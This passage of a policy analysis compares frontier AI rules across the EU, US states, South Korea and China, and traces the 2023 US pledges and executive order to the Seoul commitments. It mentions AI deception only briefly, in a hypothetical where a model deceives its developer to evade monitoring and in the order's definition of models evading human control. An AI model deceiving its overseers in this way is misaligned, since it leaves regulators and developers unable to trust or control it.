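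- The market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, at least in some respects.
- Its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce workable rules.
- Demand doesn't fall much when compliance makes products dearer or less capable.
- Selling different versions in different places is expensive.

The last condition matters most for frontier models. Suppose a developer would lose $3 million in other markets by selling an EU-compliant version of its model worldwide. It will sell that version everywhere if a second version would cost $10 million to build and maintain, but will sell two versions if the second would cost only $1 million.

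Schwab and colleagues present both sides of a dispute about which case applies to AI. One side argues that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so complying with each set of rules separately is cheap. Frontier general-purpose models could be an exception if European rules eventually require changes to the model itself. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU Code of Practice already apply to the model, which would make the Code a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

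Both accounts seem right about different parts of a standard. When a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, the result applies in every market, so European testing requirements could easily spread beyond Europe. Filters, reports to regulators and release dates are much easier to vary by country.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for a de jure Brussels effect. Governments may think the EU's blueprint is good, encounter it in international negotiations, find EU-style rules easy to impose because their companies already comply, or adopt the rules to satisfy trade conditions. They tentatively expected both de jure and de facto effects for parts of the EU's AI Act. They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because US rules would probably be less strict, and doubted a de facto "Beijing effect" because companies often already make separate products for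 China.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect, as did an article in the Network Law Review. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, found that only Peru had passed laws echoing the Act, while Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. By mid-2026 Schwab and colleagues counted four countries (Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) with bills that would require developers to evaluate models, assess risks and report incidents, but none of the bills had become law.

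There is less evidence on the de facto form. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers worldwide still used the vocabulary of the EU's data protection law, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act, and did so in a supplementary document. This reveals little about safety testing, because companies would not normally describe tests for biological weapons risks in a privacy policy, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only about three months.

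Brussels and other governments may influence each other's AI rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts one-way influence from Brussels with experimentalist governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators adjust to one another. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, includes an example of such adjustment. European legislators told CSIS that the G7's 2023 code for AI developers had directly inspired parts of the Act.

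### A race to the bottom, or cheaper tests for everyone

Competition could also make rules more alike by weakening them. In the race-to-the-bottom argument, companies move to wherever regulation costs them least, and governments weaken their rules to keep them. Suppose two countries get a payoff of 3 each if both require strict tests and 2 each if neither does. If only one requires them, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each country is then better off dropping the tests whatever the other does, so both drop them. They end up with the same standard, but both are worse off than if both had required strict tests.

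Drezner objects that globalisation should then have produced similar rules everywhere, yet rules on data privacy and genetically modified food remained far apart. Simmons and colleagues called the evidence for a race to the bottom in social spending "decidedly mixed". For frontier AI, much depends on whether a rule applies where a model is trained or where it is sold. A developer can avoid a rule on training by moving. It can't avoid a rule on sales that way, but it can respond to one such as the AI Act by delaying or withholding a European release. Governments may therefore worry less about losing laboratories than about getting new models late, as British ministers have.

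The opposing argument starts from the money and time spent repeating tests. Suppose five countries each require their own test, and each test costs $2 million and takes a month. The developer pays $10 million and, if the tests run in sequence, waits five months. A common test that cost $3 million and took six weeks would save the developer $7 million and about three and a half months. The money may be trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model, but the delay probably matters.

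In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that European requirements could spread in this way if regulators made evaluation reports portable. Each report would state which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then apply its own threshold without repeating the test. Christoph acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce and that agreed methods lag behind the science. Countries hoping to build their own AI industries may also prefer domestic tests, even expensive ones, because running them develops local expertise.

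Portable reports would lower the cost of having different standards, which could reduce the pressure to adopt a common one. In the game above, both countries are still better off with a common standard if the payoff from separate standards rises from 1 to 1.8, but not if it rises above 2. Cheaper testing also doesn't settle how demanding the tests should be, and a developer could sensibly campaign for one test that every country accepts and that is easy to pass. The two arguments can therefore both be correct, since countries could adopt the same testing methods while lowering their thresholds.

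### Observations that would separate the theories

Timing can help distinguish learning from imitation. A government that adopts a test before anyone has results from it can't have learned that the test works. The effect of imitation should also fade sooner than that of learning. When Shipan and Volden used other cities' policies from two years earlier, the estimated effect of imitation fell by almost half, and that of learning by less than a quarter.

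The theories also differ on which countries a government will follow. Competition predicts that it will respond to rivals for the same investment, and coercion predicts that it will respond to a country it depends on. If the pressure ends, a coerced government should gradually move back towards its old policy, while one that adopted a common standard to avoid the disadvantages of having different rules has no reason to abandon it.

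A good test of the Brussels effect is whether other governments copy features peculiar to EU law. South Korea is one of the few countries with a compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues report that it chose 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, as one of three conditions that a model must meet. The revoked US order of 2023 used the same number. Korea may have followed the US, but it could equally have wanted to avoid burdening its own developers or to allow for the growth of models since the EU chose its figure.

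Europe's retreat is harder still to interpret. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* described European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act as the United States deregulated, which suggests competition. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules, which looks like coercion. The EU did postpone major provisions, but the article concludes that public sources can't separate American pressure from real difficulties in implementing the law. There is some support for the implementation explanation, since according to Christoph, European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards for high-risk AI systems and aimed to publish them only in late 2026. The case for coercion would be stronger if the EU had also postponed rules that were ready to apply, or if internal drafts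 had changed soon after a tariff threat.

Statistics are unlikely to settle such questions soon. Shipan and Volden had more than 32,000 observations, while researchers studying frontier AI have a few dozen jurisdictions and about three years of policy. They will have to rely on drafts with known dates, officials' correspondence and cases where two theories predict different choices by the same government.

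## Comparing the texts: how far national rules already agree

By December 2026 the European Union, three American states, South Korea and China had adopted rules that could apply to frontier developers. The European and American rules have very similar procedures, under which a developer should write down how it looks for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds one. They differ more on which models and dangers they cover. South Korea's law is broadly similar to them, while China's binding rules mainly concern the content that a public AI service might generate.

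### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

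The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed major parts of the Act. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Europe has therefore not yet retreated on frontier models. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of any AI system whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

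California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and most of the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026, though the law's main duties begin only in 2028.

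South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date from August 2023. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers more of the risks that concern frontier evaluators than the Interim Measures do, but it has no legal force.

The last row of the table covers Executive Order 14409, the voluntary federal scheme of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement.

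| Rules | Who is covered | Risks named | Evaluation required | Outside review | Incident-reporting deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the AI Office designates | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; large-scale manipulation | Yes | Part of the Code, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal or recall |
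| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; loss of control | Yes, by the developer's own published method | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
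| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | Safety risks throughout the system's life; no list of hazards | Risk assessment, with results sent to the science ministry | Not required | None fixed | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order |
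| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Mainly illegal or discriminatory content, and breaches of privacy and intellectual property | Security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Regulators handle a compulsory filing | Prompt report of illegal content; no fixed number of days | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |
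| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer models with strong cyber capabilities | Cyber operations | No; a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Federal agencies | None | None |

The penalties differ greatly. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation and about 30,000 times Korea's. The effect on a company also depends on how likely it thinks a fine is, which cannot be determined from the laws.

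### A written framework everywhere, a required test nowhere

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were bills from American states, including one that California's governor had vetoed. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. Four measures appeared in all nine: a written safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also included security measures, such as protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

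All nine documents agree, but seven of them are American, and the state bills borrow from one another. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The sample doesn't include Korea or China. The comparison is therefore good evidence that American states and the EU have converged on a procedure, but little evidence of worldwide agreement.

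CSIS argues that the texts evolved together because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on them, and it doubts that the Brussels effect explains their similarity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired the EU Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote a report that California's governor had commissioned. CSIS's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out imitation or learning, since these experts could have carried ideas from one government to the next.

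The shared procedure also leaves much to the developer. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law from a database of AI legislation, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" assessing dangerous capabilities, using thresholds it chooses itself. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same matters. Neither law specifies a test that every developer must run or a maximum score. The EU Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of evaluations, but it also lets developers define the levels of risk they will accept.

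China has gone further towards a numerical standard, though for a different hazard. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that has providers check a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions concern matters such as political content and discrimination, so a model could pass and still be capable of breaking into a hospital's network. Framework 2.0 discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but sets no comparable pass mark for them.

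Legislators have found outside review harder to agree on than written frameworks. Signatories of the EU Code commit to external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find a qualified evaluator. California's legislators added a requirement to hire outside reviewers in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators did much the same after fierce opposition. Developers in both states now only have to disclose how much they used outside reviewers.

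Illinois kept a duty of this kind and is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). CSIS discusses this requirement under third-party evaluations, but the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law. An auditor would not have to test whether the model can do anything dangerous to conclude that the developer had followed its own framework.

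### The same event under different reporting rules

The American bills share a core list of dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes carried out with little human control. The newer bills add loss of control over the model. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the possible harm from a single incident must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The CSIS comparison mentions only deaths, but serious injuries alone can meet the statute's threshold.

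CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of danger and harm than those of any American state. That is generally right, but the comparison depends on the event. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that both regimes cover, and nobody is hurt. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, the developer need not report the theft, because theft of the weights must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury.

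Suppose a frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside of testing, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would have to report this within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, even if it caused no harm. The EU's categories of serious incident are based on harms and security breaches, so the same deception might not count there.

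Deadlines that look comparable can also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that took ten days to confirm its suspicions could miss New York's deadline before it thought California's 15 days had begun.

The state laws come closest to mutual recognition in their treatment of federal rules. Both states may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither law extends this to foreign rules, so a report filed with the EU would not satisfy either state's requirements, however thorough it was.

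### Where 5 × 10^25 operations puts a model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it worldwide. The training compute is five times the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission and take on all four duties, unless it can persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

The model has half the computation needed for coverage in California and New York, so neither law imposes obligations on the developer for it, no matter how large the company is or how dangerous the model turns out to be. Korea's threshold is the same, so the model fails the first of that country's three conditions. China's binding rules apply if the developer offers the model to the public there, regardless of computation. The voluntary US federal scheme is based on cyber capability, not computation.

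California and New York count the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model gets rewards for good results) as well as those in the original run. If the developer used another 6 × 10^25 operations on these, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and both laws would apply. Even then, a developer with revenue of $100 million would only have to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about its risks. It would not need a safety framework, which is required only when revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's civil penalty for failing to report an incident also applies only to large developers.

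The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers about six times as many models as California's threshold of 10^26, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by CSIS. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The comparison leaves out California's revenue condition, which could widen the gap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). Those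 models therefore fall outside California's law even under its broad way of counting. A reply to the post pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

So a threshold of 10^26 can exclude frontier models even when their developer is one of the companies the law was written for. SB 53's main duties apply to each frontier model, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents with other models. If Anthropic trained one model above the threshold and a more capable one below it, only the first would need a transparency report. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the threshold for leaving an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. McCandlish added that Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting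 point and had recommended 10^25 since June.

Adopting 10^25 would align the American laws with the EU's, but models below the threshold would still become more capable as training methods improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need 8 × 10^25 in 2026, which is below California's threshold. By 2029 it would need 10^25 and would no longer exceed the EU's threshold either. Progress could be faster or slower, but the lower threshold only delays the problem. In the meantime, it covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

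The EU can designate a smaller model individually. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but legislators would have to pass them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose ways of dealing with risks from smaller developers, but legislators dropped that provision. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's previous frontier bill in 2024, one of his objections was that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same main compute threshold.

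### The same words in different hands

Two regulators can enforce the same wording differently. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to a new office within its financial regulator, which can write further rules and charges its costs to the large developers it supervises. Both laws prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but courts in the two states may interpret these provisions differently.

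Outsiders will find it hard to check. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and developers may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. The public will have to rely on annual summaries that don't identify companies, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. These limits complicate the case for disclosure in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Regulators should learn a good deal about developers under these laws, but other governments will find out less about the regulators.

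The European Commission says it still prefers to start with private technical discussions with developers, and that it may use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Korea's science ministry promised at least a year without fines after its law took effect. In early 2026, the EU and Korean duties were both in force, but neither government was imposing fines for breaches of them.

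Comparing texts can also understate a government's powers. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalties and grants no power to stop a release. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. A comparison of AI laws would have missed that power, because it comes from trade law. Evidence of convergence in practice would have to come from decisions, such as whether two regulators that receive the same evaluation report demand the same changes.

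### Who speaks for the United States

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called pre-emption. Congress has not passed such a law for frontier AI, although the White House and several legislators have tried to get one passed. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in a large budget bill, then dropped the moratorium.

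In December 2025, the administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order could not itself repeal those laws. New York's RAISE Act was the first major state AI law to pass after the order, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The original bill had allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Federal pressure may have contributed to the reduction, but so may industry lobbying and the governor's wish to match California's law.

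In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. Proposals since then have varied widely. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a much stricter proposal from September. It would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

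A foreign government that expects pre-emption still can't tell whether American rules will become weaker or stronger. One draft could suspend some of California's duties and put little in their place, while the other would give Washington a power that isn't in California's law.

Meanwhile, US states have set much of the standard that developers follow in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three. A developer that wants a single incident procedure for California and New York will probably report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. That deadline could therefore spread to California without a change in California's law, much as EU rules spread abroad through the Brussels effect.

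Foreign governments can't negotiate with California or New York as they would with the federal government, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties. The federal officials who do negotiate abroad spent September urging the G20 not to create new AI rules. In January 2027, an Australian regulator that wanted to match the American deadline for reporting incidents could choose New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days, or follow the federal government, which sets none. Each choice would be a defensible reading of American policy, and Congress could replace all three.

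The state laws give some support to Henna Virkkunen's claim that the United States is arriving at protections like Europe's, and they are better evidence for it than a settlement over teenagers' use of social media. It is uncertain how long these laws will last. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election, but sees a chance of a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

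## Case: the US measures of 2023 and their reversal in 2025

The United States has already announced measures on frontier AI and then withdrawn them. Between July and October 2023, President Biden's administration collected safety pledges from 15 companies and ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In between, several governments founded testing institutes, and Britain and South Korea also gathered company pledges. Some of these governments borrowed from the American measures, but they also had other reasons to act.

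### The pledges and the order

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. They promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining pledges were to report publicly on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*,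 2023).

The administration presented the pledges as temporary. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. The accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration was already drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. It issued the order, but the legislation never passed.

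Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

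Until the secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but officials could still have used the cluster reports to learn who was able to train a covered model before anyone did so.

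The reporting provisions did not require a model to pass any test. A developer whose model had helped testers design a weapon would have complied by reporting the result and any safety measures it had taken. There was also no common test. NIST had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines, and until then companies were to report whatever tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication.

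Biden could impose the reporting duty on private companies because the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Another part of the order used emergency economic powers. It directed the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. A foreign government could therefore reasonably interpret the order as a safety measure, an attempt to monitor foreign AI development, or both.

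### Who was following whom at Bletchley

Biden's order came out on a Monday, two days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The G7 issued its code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as the order (CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*). On the day the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the American embassy in London. She hoped that American domestic policies would "serve as a model for global policy" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The order also told the secretary of state to encourage allies to support company pledges like the American ones. Washington clearly meant its measures to influence others, but this doesn't show that they did.

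Commentators at the time disagreed about the direction of influence. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted the British political scientist Anand Menon, who thought the American announcements had "cut across" the prime minister's summit. The law firm Linklaters, in *Global AI Summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*, called the order the most striking example of the momentum around the summit. The summit may well explain why Biden signed the order that week, but it is less likely to explain why there was an order at all, since the White House had announced one in July.

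The dates of the announcements are weak evidence of which government influenced the other, because the two had been talking privately. Sunak had sought Biden's support for the summit in June. The July fact sheet listed 20 countries that the White House had consulted about the pledges, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, six days before Harris announced the American one, but either government could have been reacting to what the other had told it over the summer.

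When Sunak (2023) announced the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he cited British intelligence assessments, a warning from hundreds of AI experts about the risk of extinction, and the problem of companies "marking their own homework", but no American policy. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as a permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British body with £100 million of funding that had been building its team for four months. On this evidence, Britain would probably have founded its institute without the American order.

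Britain, America's closest partner on AI safety, had early notice of Washington's plans but also declined to copy the order's compulsory part. Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate", and his AI minister confirmed during the summit that the government planned no AI bill for the next session of Parliament.

### Why other countries founded institutes

The Commerce Department said the American institute would support the department's new responsibilities under the order, according to The CyberWire's *The Bletchley Declaration follows the US Executive Order on artificial intelligence*. The order did not create the institute, however. The department set it up within NIST to write guidelines, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and work with foreign counterparts, including the planned British institute, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*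 (2023).

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* quoted him on the growing international awareness of AI safety. The institute opened in February 2024. In a later presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traced its origins to the G7's Hiroshima process and the British summit and did not mention the American order. Trump had revoked the order by then, which might have made it awkward to mention. But the list of tasks that Japan's economy ministry, METI, published at the founding also gives reason to doubt the order's influence, since it included cooperation with the American and British institutes. Japan seems to have wanted a counterpart to those two bodies, which would make the US institute a likelier influence than the order's reporting duty.

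SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, described the order as part of the background to Korea's planned institute, along with the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley summit. SPRi wasn't speaking for the ministers who made the decision, and it didn't indicate how much each item mattered. Korea made its commitment at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which it hosted jointly with Britain, so the summits were probably a more immediate cause. Singapore had agreed at Bletchley to build testing tools with the new British institute. In its statement that week, Germany expressed only an interest in "exploring possibilities of cooperation".

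All these governments were also responding to the same technology. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off a worldwide rush of investment. Fortune (2023) reported that when the White House announced its pledges, European legislators were already negotiating the AI Act and the UN secretary-general had appointed a board to report on global AI governance. Many governments would therefore have acted on AI in 2023 and 2024 whatever Washington did.

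Shared alarm at ChatGPT helps explain why Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea acted when they did, but not why they all chose a government testing body and called it an AI safety institute. The same alarm could have led to new regulators, research grants or only speeches. Some of these governments were presumably copying, but they could have been copying Britain rather than the United States, since Sunak announced his institute first.

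### The American pledges reappear in Seoul

The evidence of American influence is much stronger for company commitments, because the wording can be compared. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (October 2023), a guide to what frontier developers' safety policies might contain, described nine processes and attributed six of them to commitments that leading companies had made to the White House in July. Those six cover seven of the eight White House commitments, leaving out only the promise to apply AI to society's great problems.

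At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list of "current best practices" in the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House pledges in the same order, often in the same words. For example, the phrase "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" appears in both documents. The UK government acknowledged in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the new commitments built on earlier ones, including the White House pledges, the Bletchley agreements and the G7 code.

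Nine of the 16 signatories had already made the White House pledges. Of the other seven, only xAI was American. Mistral is French, Naver and Samsung are Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu is Chinese. The White House had negotiated its list with mostly American companies, and within ten months the list had gained signatories in four more countries. Governments may have wanted pledges because of ChatGPT, but that can't explain why a Chinese developer signed a text that used the White House's wording.

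Signatories of the Seoul text promised to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This was the most demanding part of the text, and it was not in the White House pledges. The British guide had described a similar process, called "responsible capability scaling", which included preparations to pause development. The guide presented its contents as a survey of ideas from companies, academics and campaigners, not as government policy. So Britain passed along both the American list and an idea that was circulating among developers and researchers.

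The order's reporting duty had no real equivalent in Seoul, where companies agreed only to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, as appropriate. Ministers meeting the next day recognised the danger of models that could evade human oversight, including through deception, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Biden's definition of a dual-use model had described the same danger in similar terms. But the concern was common among AI researchers, so the similarity is much weaker evidence of borrowing than eight pledges in the same sequence.

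### The revocation and the three changes that followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. It was one of 78 actions rescinded by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), listed between an order on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The document's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy. Foreign officials could infer from this that Trump rejected Biden's policies in general, but not what he thought about testing frontier models.

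Three days later, Trump signed a second order, specifically about AI, that directed senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025). The agencies' work therefore didn't end automatically. A later president could use the same powers again, because the revocation didn't affect the Defense Production Act, and in March Trump informed Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks, which the Biden order had also drawn on, remained in effect.

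When the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, they gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Their refusal is therefore poor evidence that Britain had adopted American policy.

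Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days later, and the government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became CAISI in June, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in US federal priorities from AI safety to AI security. Britain may have been adjusting to what the new administration was likely to want, but it can't have copied the American name, which the United States adopted four months later.

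The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on the day Trump revoked the order. As in 2023, the release of a new model makes the effect of US policy hard to isolate. Governments that talked more about competition and security in February 2025 could have been reacting to Washington, to DeepSeek or to both.

### What remained

| Measure | What it depended on | After January 2025 |
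|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to the US government | The executive order | Ended |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements between NIST and each company | By 2026, CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| US institute | A Commerce Department decision | Renamed CAISI |
| UK institute | A British government decision | Renamed the AI Security Institute |
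| Seoul commitments | Company pledges | More companies joined |
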